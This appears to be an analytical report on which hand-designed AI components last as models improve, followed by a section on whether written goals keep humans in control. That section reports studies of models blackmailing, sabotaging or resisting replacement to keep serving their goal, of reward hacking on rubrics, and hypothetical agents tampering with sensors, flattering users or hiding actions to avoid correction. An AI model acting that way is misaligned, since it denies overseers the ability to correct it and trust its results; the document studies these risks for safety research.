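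As far as the public evidence shows, the leading developers haven't switched to gain that small advantage. *Kimi K3*, the description Moonshot published with its model, lists a vocabulary of 160,000 tokens. *tiktoken 0.14.0* (Jain, 2026) describes OpenAI's package, updated in August, as a byte-pair tokenizer for the company's models. Anthropic changed its tokenizer with Claude Opus 4.7 but still used tokens. Playcode's *real price of frontier models* (2026) reports that Claude's tokenizer produced 1.36 to 1.73 times as many tokens as GPT's on identical files.

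Developers have several plausible reasons to stay with tokens. Pagnoni and colleagues note that existing software suits token models, so the theoretical savings from byte models may not materialize. Converting a finished model can also make it worse. When they turned Llama 3.1 into a byte model with a fairly short further training run, its score on an easy science exam fell from 83.4 to 66.6. The evidence for byte models also comes from small experiments. According to *You Can Learn Tokenization End-to-End with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), byte models have beaten token models in training runs of about 10²² operations, but the largest runs are tens of thousands of times bigger. A developer who switched would risk a very expensive training run for a gain of a few points.

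### Skills and instruction files

A skill is a folder with a file of instructions for one kind of task, such as preparing a tax return, and sometimes scripts or reference material. An agent opens the skill when that kind of task comes up. An instruction file, often called AGENTS.md, belongs to one code repository, and the agent reads it at the start of every session. It might cover how to run the tests, where to put new files and which library the team prefers. Skills are mostly know-how, while instruction files mix know-how with the team's choices.

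A shared format probably helped skills spread, because a team can write a skill once and use it with agents from several companies. Anthropic declared its format an open standard in December 2025. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) noted in October that the company had handed the format to a standards body, as it had already done with its protocol for connecting models to tools. Better agents may also have increased the demand for skills, since people now give them specialised jobs that nobody would have trusted them with in 2024.

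*SkillsBench* (2026) compared agents on the same tasks with no skill, a human-prepared skill, or a model-written skill. The agents using model-written skills worked in a fresh session and didn't see the reasoning from the session that wrote them. Across three combinations of model and harness, the human-prepared skills raised the pass rate by 18.2 to 24.8 percentage points, while the model-written ones lowered it by 8.1 to 11.5. *SoK* (2026), a survey that draws on an earlier version of the benchmark, reports a gain of 18.8 points from skills of moderate length and a loss of 2.9 from exhaustive ones.

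Models do much better when they can test what they write. *FinSkillBench* (2026), a benchmark of investment tasks, gave its agents only 12 turns to write a skill, reload it and solve the problem, and attributes their poor results partly to unchecked instructions. *Skill∞* (2026) describes a system that starts from a generic skill and improves it automatically. On 83 tasks from *SkillsBench*, agents passed 45.5% without a skill, 56.4% with human-prepared skills and 60.7% with the improved ones.

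The average hides large differences between subjects. The automatic system scored 92% on mathematics, against 40% for the human-prepared skills, but did worse on science, cybersecurity and finance (27% against 38% on finance). Each subject had only 5 to 14 tasks, so these differences are rough. Even so, people may have known things about finance that the system couldn't discover by trial and error.

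Another system, *SkillOS* (2026), used reinforcement learning to train an 8-billion-parameter model to maintain a collection of skills for other models. In a simulated household, the training added 7.9 points when a small model used the skills and 9.5 when the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did. If stronger models needed know-how less, the gain should have been smaller for Gemini.

Instruction files have done much less well. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) ran four coding agents on real software problems with and without these files. The agents generally followed the files, which made them test more and explore more widely, and every kind of file raised the cost. Developer-written files raised the success rate slightly and model-written files lowered it slightly, but neither change was statistically significant. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) points out that failing to find a significant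 effect doesn't prove there isn't one.

The likely reason for the difference is that an agent can find most of what an instruction file contains by reading the code. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* recommends including only specific instructions that the codebase doesn't already provide. But a good skill may contain information that an agent couldn't find by reading the task.

### Four rival predictors

**Training signal.** Learning can displace a component only if there is some way to score the alternatives. *The bitter lesson boundary is a gradient, not a binary*, a note on software design, ranks tasks by how easily and reliably someone can check the result. Tasks with unit tests rank highest, followed by those with rough scores, users' corrections, and outcomes that arrive much later, such as a customer leaving. Tasks with only anecdotal evidence rank last. The note predicts that the bitter lesson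 applies most strongly where there is a decent signal, but leaves open whether the ranking predicts which components disappear. Developers can also create a signal where none existed, for example by logging users' corrections, so a component that looks safe now may be displaced later.

**Access to information.** However capable a model is, it can't deduce which vault a team stores its passwords in, or that a library changed last week. If a component lasts because it supplies such information, it should disappear once the model can look the information up. For example, Raykar describes how early coding tools cut the codebase into pieces and put the most relevant ones into the prompt, while newer tools let the model search for itself. But some information is never written down, and Breunig argues in *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* that many things are hard to reduce to data.

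**Shared interfaces.** When outside parties build on a component, changing it means persuading them to change too. For example, developers pay by the token, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives a price of $8 per million input tokens. This billing protects the use of tokens more than any particular tokenizer. According to Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.7*, the new tokenizer turned the same text into up to 1.35 times as many tokens. At an unchanged price per token, a document that had cost $1.00 to send could cost $1.35, and customers had to adjust. Billing doesn't require tokens, since a company could charge by the byte.

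**Effort of learning.** A model may be able to learn something that is still easier to write down. Multiplication has a perfect training signal, but nobody wants to replace a calculator's circuits with a neural network. *The bitter lesson has a boundary* explains this by contrasting multiplication, whose definition determines every answer, with the edge detectors of early computer vision, which relied on a theory of seeing that turned out to be inadequate.

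Physics has harder cases. Nielsen quotes the physicist Kyle Cranmer, who says that some calculations about subatomic particles are nearly hopeless for ordinary deep learning but work when researchers build in the symmetries of the laws of physics. Learning those symmetries from scratch seems to take far more data and computation. Sutton lists symmetries among the things researchers shouldn't build in. Cranmer and Sutton could both be right if computation eventually becomes cheap enough, since this predictor implies only that know-how lasts until learning it costs less than writing it.

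### Ten cases

In the table below, "lasts" means the predictor implies that people will keep designing the component, and "goes" means it implies that the component will be displaced. A question mark means the entry is disputed. The hazard filter case is the decision about what to exclude, and the evaluator case is the use of a separate agent to check the work.

| Component | What had happened by late 2026 | Goal or know-how | Signal | Access | Interface | Cost |
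| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quality filter | Partial replacement by trained classifiers? | Goes | Goes | Goes | Goes | Lasts |
| Hazard filter | No displacement | Lasts | Lasts | Lasts | Goes | Lasts? |
| Step-by-step prompt | Removal, on tasks that models do well | Goes | Goes | Goes | Goes | Goes |
| Sprint decomposition | Removal, in one harness | Goes | Goes | Goes | Goes | Goes |
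| Separate evaluator | Removal on easy tasks only? | Goes | Goes | Goes | Goes | Lasts? |
| Rubric | Models taking over the writing, mostly in research | Lasts | Goes | Lasts? | Goes | Goes |
| Written principles | No displacement | Lasts | Lasts? | Lasts | Lasts | Lasts? |
| Tokenizer | No displacement | Goes | Goes | Goes | Lasts? | Lasts |
| Skills file | Models taking over the writing in tests only? | Goes | Goes | Lasts? | Lasts | Lasts? |
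| Project convention | No displacement | Lasts? | Lasts? | Lasts | Lasts? | Lasts |
| Correct if the disputed outcomes count as lasting | | 5 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 10 |
| Correct if they count as displacement | | 8 | 9 | 7 | 8 | 7 |

The outcomes for the quality filter, the evaluator and the skills file are disputed because displacement has begun but is far from complete. Which predictor looks best depends on how these three are counted. If they count as having lasted, cost predicts every outcome correctly, while the goal label predicts only half, fewer than the seven one would get right by writing "lasts" in every row. If they count as displaced, training signal does best, with nine correct.

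The comparison also favors resource use as a predictor of displacement, because we mostly infer resource use from the outcome it is meant to predict, so the prediction can hardly fail. Researchers have measured roughly how much computation it takes to do without tokenizers and quality filters. For most of the other rows, the main evidence about resource use is what developers chose to do, and developers tend to keep whatever takes the fewest resources to keep.

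How to classify some of the other entries depends on details. "Put each database change in its own numbered file" is a goal if the team prefers to work that way, but know-how if it only records what a tool requires. For rubrics, access depends on whether a criterion records a fact or an organisation's own choice.

### What the goal label adds

A simple rule predicts that a component will be displaced if it has a training signal and the model can get the information it needs, and will survive otherwise. In the table, this rule agrees with the goal label in nine of the ten rows. The exception is the skills file, where both the prediction and the outcome are disputed. The goal label therefore adds almost nothing to the other two predictors in these cases.

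Goals often lack both a signal and accessible information, which may be why the label predicts displacement as well as it does. The online shop's choice of seven quiet days, for example, had neither before the owner made it. Rubrics are an exception, because people's judgements can supply a signal.

The distinction may still help explain why a signal or some information is missing, and how long the gap will last. Suppose the shop has one rule for spotting fraudulent refunds and another that puts a customer's goodwill above a small loss. At first, a model might have no way to learn either. Five years of fraud records could make the first rule unnecessary, because a model could learn from them how to spot fraud. It could also learn from them what goodwill costs, but not how much the owner should be willing to pay for it.

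This would be worth testing on pairs of components, one stating a goal and the other supplying know-how, where both currently lack a signal and accessible information. If developers collected much more data about both, the distinction predicts that the know-how would be displaced first. None of the ten cases is such a pair.

Ten cases are also too few to show how often any predictor is right. Even if they were a random sample, five correct answers out of ten would be compatible with a true rate between about 19% and 81%. They are not random, because well-documented and surprising components are more likely to attract attention, and two of the cases, step-by-step prompts and sprints, are nearly the same. Public code repositories offer a better sample, since their version histories record every line developers have added to or deleted from an instruction file. Researchers could take the files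 as they stood in early 2025, have people label each line without seeing its later history, and check which lines survived.

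## Do lasting goal components keep humans in control of what AI pursues?

Those version histories might show that lines stating goals far outlast lines supplying know-how, and people might still be writing principles, rubrics and success criteria in twenty years. A hopeful reader could then conclude that people had kept control of what AI systems pursue, because anyone could read a system's document to learn its purpose and whoever had the authority could change a line, which nobody can do with billions of weights.

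Lasting goal components keep humans in control only if people write the goal, the wording matches what they mean, training instils that goal in the model, and people can change it later. The document stating the goal can stay in use even when one of these conditions fails.

A written goal can last without keeping people in control of what the assistant pursues. The online shop's success criterion is a solved problem followed by seven quiet days. A model may have drafted it, and the owner may have approved it without much thought. The shop can easily count quiet days, but a customer who gave up in disgust is quiet too. If the shop trains its assistant on that count, the assistant may learn to wear people down. If the owner later changes seven days to thirty, the assistant may carry on as before.

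If each step worked nine times out of ten, independently of the others, all four would work together only about 66% of the time.

### Writing the goal and approving it

When a model drafts a criterion, its owner no longer has to decide what to ask for, but has to notice what is wrong with the draft and what is missing, which is harder. In Anthropic's harness for building applications, models wrote long lists of success criteria. Someone who approves such a list after skimming it is formally its author but has decided very little of what it asks for.

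*Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation Using an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) offers some encouraging evidence that people catch faults in such drafts. Software developers revised rubrics that a model had drafted for judging bug fixes. They loosened 10 rubrics that stuck too closely to one known fix, and removed factual errors or invented explanations from 9. None of the drafts needed a complete rewrite. But these counts come from the developers' own edits, so they leave out any faults the developers missed.

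Reviewers miss some errors, and their attitude to AI affects how many. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checked labels that an AI system had suggested. Those who liked AI left more of its errors uncorrected and were less accurate overall. Sceptics caught more errors but sometimes changed labels that were right. Participants also showed a weak tendency to report fewer errors to save work.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats this as part of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount evidence against it. The strength of the bias varies with the task, the interface and whether anyone holds the reviewer accountable. In one study the report cites, people who wrote with a chatbot's help shifted toward the opinions in its suggestions, both in the text and in their own views.

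That finding is more worrying for goals than for facts. A reviewer can look up a doubtful claim about two drugs, but can only compare a doubtful goal with what they want, and reading the draft may already have changed what they want.

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people judge answers using criteria that a model wrote. Two annotators picked the better of two answers to each of 100 requests, so guessing would match the reference choice 50% of the time. They matched it 92% of the time with human-written rubrics and 61% with rubrics from Google's Gemini.

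In one case from the benchmark, a user asked what the savings would be on 120,000 over 30 years but gave no interest rate. The human rubric required the answer to ask for the rate. The model's rubric checked the arithmetic, so it favoured an answer that assumed 3%.

The annotators had to apply the rubrics rather than criticise them, so the experiment doesn't show how many faults they would have caught. Zhang and colleagues also chose hard cases, including many where the worse answer was longer or better formatted, so the gap is probably smaller on ordinary requests. But the result shows that a competent person later in the process can't make up for bad criteria if their job is to follow them.

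Across seven models used as judges, accuracy was 22 to 28 percentage points higher with human-written rubrics than with rubrics the models had written themselves. Having the models write more rubrics or refine their existing ones didn't close the gap. The models date from early 2026 or before, so newer ones may do better.

### Saying what one means

People can fail to express what they want even when they write every word themselves. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) examined 48 expert-written rubrics from two benchmarks of practical work. In 10 of them, more of the score depended on the requirements that a panel of experts considered less essential.

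In the shop's rubric for the broken vase, offering a refund or replacement was worth 5 points and apologising 1, so answer A, which offered the refund, beat answer B. If those two weights are swapped but all three criteria stay as the owner wrote them, A still scores 0.67, but B scores 0.89 and wins without offering the customer anything.

Even a mathematically precise goal can differ from what people wanted. *AuXSpec* (2026) deals with formal specifications of small programs. Each specification includes a postcondition, which is a logical statement of what must be true of the program's output, and a short program that checks whether an output meets it. A computer can prove that the checking program agrees with the postcondition in every case, but not that the postcondition is what anyone wanted.

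For example, suppose the task is to find the largest number in a list, but the postcondition requires only that the output be at least as large as every number in the list. For the list 3, 8, 5, an output of 1,000 satisfies the postcondition. The checking program will also accept 1,000, and the proof that the program matches the postcondition will succeed.

Human review and proofs together revealed specification errors in 14 of 300 such problems. Human review alone revealed 9 of these errors, and in all 9 cases a proof had already succeeded against the wrong specification.

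The reviewers found 21 of the 22 problems known to contain an error of any kind, though other problems may contain errors that nobody has found. It helped that they had a fixed question to ask about each part and a plain description of the task to compare it with. Someone reviewing a set of principles for a model usually has no such description, because the principles are supposed to be the description and can be compared only with what the developer had in mind.

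### From the text to the model

Training adjusts a model's weights, rather than copying a document into them, until the model's answers resemble good examples or earn high scores. Very different dispositions can produce the same answers on the training tasks, and they lead to different answers only when the model is given something new.

*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) gives an extreme example. The researchers built a model whose behaviour could depend on which of two short strings came before a question. After they used reinforcement learning on questions that began with one string, performance on the same questions with the other string fell to zero. They built the model to fail this way, so the experiment shows that such a failure is possible, but not that it is common.

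*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports how well training based on Anthropic's constitution carried over to real Claude models. The tests put a model in a fictional situation where it works as an agent and could advance its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a colleague for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did one of these things 22% of the time on average. The researchers then trained it further on different sets of examples.

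| Additional training examples | Misconduct in the tests |
| --- | --- |
| None | 22% |
| Situations much like the tests, in which the model behaves well (30 million tokens) | 15% |
| Similar situations, with answers that reason about ethics | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind (85 million tokens) | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas, rewritten to fit the constitution (3 million tokens) | about 1% |
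| The same kind of advice without the rewriting | 19% |

Showing the model thousands of examples of good conduct in nearly the same situation helped surprisingly little. The advice examples worked much better, although they were ordinary conversations where the user faced the dilemma and the model used no tools. So what the model learned from the principles also applied in situations quite unlike its training.

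The last two rows show where the constitution's text made a difference. In the rewriting step, Claude read the relevant part of the constitution along with a draft answer, then revised the answer to follow it. People wrote the principles, but a model interpreted them in each case, and any misreading would have gone directly into the training examples.

In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. None of the stories were specifically about blackmail, but the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, a large improvement that still left the model blackmailing in nearly one case in five. In related tests, the benefits of this kind of training lasted through later reinforcement learning.

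A developer can also mistake a good test result for success at this step. After Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on situations resembling the blackmail test, its blackmail rate dropped almost to zero. But in situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the broader training. Someone who looked only at the blackmail score would have thought both models had learned the principle.

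A model can know the constitution without fully adopting it. Models that could recall more of it also tended to behave better, but they gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe. This difference persisted in Opus 4.5. The experiments mostly used small and medium-sized models, and Kutasov and colleagues don't expect these methods to stop a model from exploiting a badly designed reward.

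### A score to aim at

A rubric used in reinforcement learning describes a good answer, but training pushes the model to satisfy the rubric by any means that works. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied how far satisfying the rubric diverges from giving a good answer.

A 7-billion-parameter model was trained to answer medical and scientific questions. One model served as the judge during training, and a panel of three stronger models checked the results separately.

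Some of the trouble came from the judge. With a cheap judge, GPT-4o-mini, the trained model increasingly got credit it hadn't earned. The share of newly credited medical criteria that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With a better judge, that share stayed between 15% and 21%.

The other problem lay in the rubrics, and the better judge didn't solve it. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the medical rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it compared the answers without them. On seven-point scales, the trained model's answers scored about 1 point higher than the original's for completeness and almost 3 points lower for conciseness, and they were less accurate.

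Mahmoud and colleagues think this happened because it is easy to list what an answer should contain but very hard to list every way it could go wrong. About 90% of the weight in their rubrics rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Less than 9% went to checking that claims were true or that the answer left something out. The trained model wrote longer answers with more claims, including more false ones. The link between the rubrics and these answers is a correlation, and all the judges were models, so it would be good for doctors to repeat the comparison.

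A rubric can be a decent guide to the answers existing models write, then become a poor one because a developer trains a model on it. This order of events matters for the hopeful conclusion. Spizzirri worried that a capable system would change what the words in its specification mean. Here, a fairly small model made an unedited list of criteria less informative within a single training run.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried the simple remedy of ignoring a random selection of the criteria at every training step, so that no single trick would work every time. On science questions, the score a stronger judge gave an ordinary training run peaked at 67.5% and then fell to about 46%. With roughly half the criteria dropped at each step, the score peaked at 69.8% and fell to about 53%.

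That helps, but stopping near the peak would have helped more. A developer can't tell from the training score when the peak has come, because that score keeps rising. Yang and colleagues could see the peak only because they used the stronger judge every 20 steps, at 20 times the price.

### Changing the goal later

People will inevitably get some goals wrong, so they need to be able to correct them. In one version of the blackmail test, a model with the goal of serving American interests learns that the company is about to replace it with a system that has different priorities. Models that chose blackmail often reasoned that being shut down would end their ability to serve that goal. They were still following their written goal, and that was their reason for resisting the people who wanted to change course. The situation was fictional, and Claude Opus 4.5 had a blackmail rate of 0% on these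 tests.

A different approach is to let the goal keep changing. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton expect future agents to learn mainly from the results of their own actions. They object to rewards based on people's advance judgements because a person who doesn't see the merit of a new strategy will mark it down, which limits what the agent can discover. They would rather base rewards on what happens, such as whether the person who ate a cake liked it, than on whether an expert thinks the recipe looks good.

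No single measurement captures everything a user might want, so they propose a reward that adapts. The user states a goal such as "improve my fitness", and a neural network turns it into a reward by selecting and combining signals. In a simple version, the reward might be

r = w₁ × hours slept + w₂ × steps walked − w₃ × resting heart rate.

The agent learns to change its behaviour to increase r, while the system adjusts the weights to increase the user's satisfaction. If the agent pushes someone into walking 25,000 steps a day and they complain about their knees, w₂ should fall.

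In this design, the user's sentence is the only goal component a person writes, because the system learns the reward function, as in the backflip experiment.

Silver and Sutton base their case for safety on people's ability to notice and correct mistakes. For example, the reward of an agent told to make paperclips could be changed at the first signs of human concern, before the agent used up the Earth's resources. They compare this to how people set goals for one another and revise those goals when someone exploits them. But they also write that "there is no guarantee of perfect alignment" and accept that people have fewer opportunities to step in when agents act alone for long periods.

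The main objection is that being able to adjust the mixture of signals doesn't help if every mixture has bad results when a very capable agent maximises it. All three fitness signals come from a wristband, so the surest way to raise them may be to tamper with the wristband. Adding the user's satisfaction gives the agent another number to influence, which it could do by flattering the user or asking for ratings only on days when they feel well.

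Correction also works only while the agent can't anticipate it or can't prevent it. A good planner accounts for likely obstacles, so if it expects the user to lower w₂ after discovering what it has been doing, the plan that scores best under the present reward may be one that keeps the user from finding out. Even if the agent hides nothing, feedback comes too late for actions that can't be undone.

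The agent also won't necessarily end up wanting what the reward measures. Many people refuse to try an addictive drug, even though taking it would feel extremely rewarding, because they have come to value things other than the reward itself. That is sensible from their point of view, but for someone designing an agent through its reward, it means the agent's values could differ from the reward in ways nobody chose, and the agent might resist having them adjusted.

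Silver and Sutton are right about the many cases where mistakes are visible and reversible, as with sore knees. Feedback will usually fix these mistakes, and probably better than a fixed rule written in advance. The objection shows only that they haven't described a safe reward, not that none exists. It is stronger for more capable agents, so years of successfully correcting weaker agents would be poor evidence about more capable ones. Rewarding only short-term results would give an agent less reason to avoid correction, but would also give up the long-term planning that makes these agents attractive.

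### Whose goals?

"Human control" can mean control by different people. Suppose a customer wants a shop's assistant to cancel a subscription at once. The shop has written a prompt instructing the assistant to offer three discounts first. The developer's principles forbid misleading people, which may or may not rule out calling a discount special when the shop offers it to everyone. The public, which has no part in the conversation, may have passed a law requiring cancelling to be as easy as signing up.

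Even if all these goals lasted for decades in written form, the outcome would still depend on which takes priority. A rule about priority is itself an unusually important goal component.

The parties don't have equal control over what the model pursues. The developer's principles shape the weights and affect every product built on the model. The shop can rewrite its prompt in an afternoon, but it can only get behaviour that the developer's training allows. The customer's request usually lasts for one conversation. The public can influence the model through laws and, occasionally, through an exercise like Anthropic's 2023 vote on principles, though the company still turned the votes into principles.

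If written principles are the goal components that last, control stays mainly with the staff of a few companies. Moonshot, for example, decided how much hacking skill to leave in Kimi, a model that anyone can download, and that decision will affect people who have never heard of the model.

Silver and Sutton's scheme moves control toward the user, but it can leave out other people the agent affects. Someone who asks an agent to increase sales may be pleased when it sends a million emails. The recipients didn't set the goal and their satisfaction isn't measured, so their objections wouldn't change the reward.

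### Making a written goal effective

The most direct test of a goal component is to change it and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. A developer could pick a line that records a real choice, such as whether an assistant volunteers that a competitor is cheaper, and train one copy of the model with that line and another with its opposite. The developer would then compare the copies in situations that neither had seen in training, such as negotiating with a supplier. The line controls some of the model's behaviour if the copies differ in the way their texts do, but if they behave alike, it at best describes what the model would have done anyway.

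The developer should then try to reverse the choice in each trained copy and record how long that takes. People have much less control over a goal if changing it requires training a new model for three months than if they can change it within a few days.

The reliability of human approval is also measurable. Aich and colleagues planted 720 faults in sound rubrics to test whether automatic warning signs would detect them. The same method would work on human reviewers. A company might learn that its staff catch 90% of contradictions but only 30% of missing criteria, in which case their approval would be weak evidence that a draft is complete. Having reviewers write down what they want before they see the draft would probably also help, because the draft couldn't influence what they write. The people who wrote the human rubrics for *RubricBench* worked in a similar way, without seeing the answers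 that others would judge.

During training, someone has to compare answers without looking at the rubric, as the panel did for Mahmoud and colleagues. When those verdicts start to diverge from the rubric score, training should stop so that people can revise the criteria. People should make at least some of the comparisons, because models that share a blind spot will agree with one another. If the rubric is meant to serve both customers and shop staff, the judges should include both.

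Finally, developers need to be able to change a model's goal whether or not the model cooperates. They can keep earlier versions of the weights, put the means of stopping an agent outside its reach, and practise using both while the system is working well. Without practice, they would first find out whether these controls work when the model has a reason to resist them.
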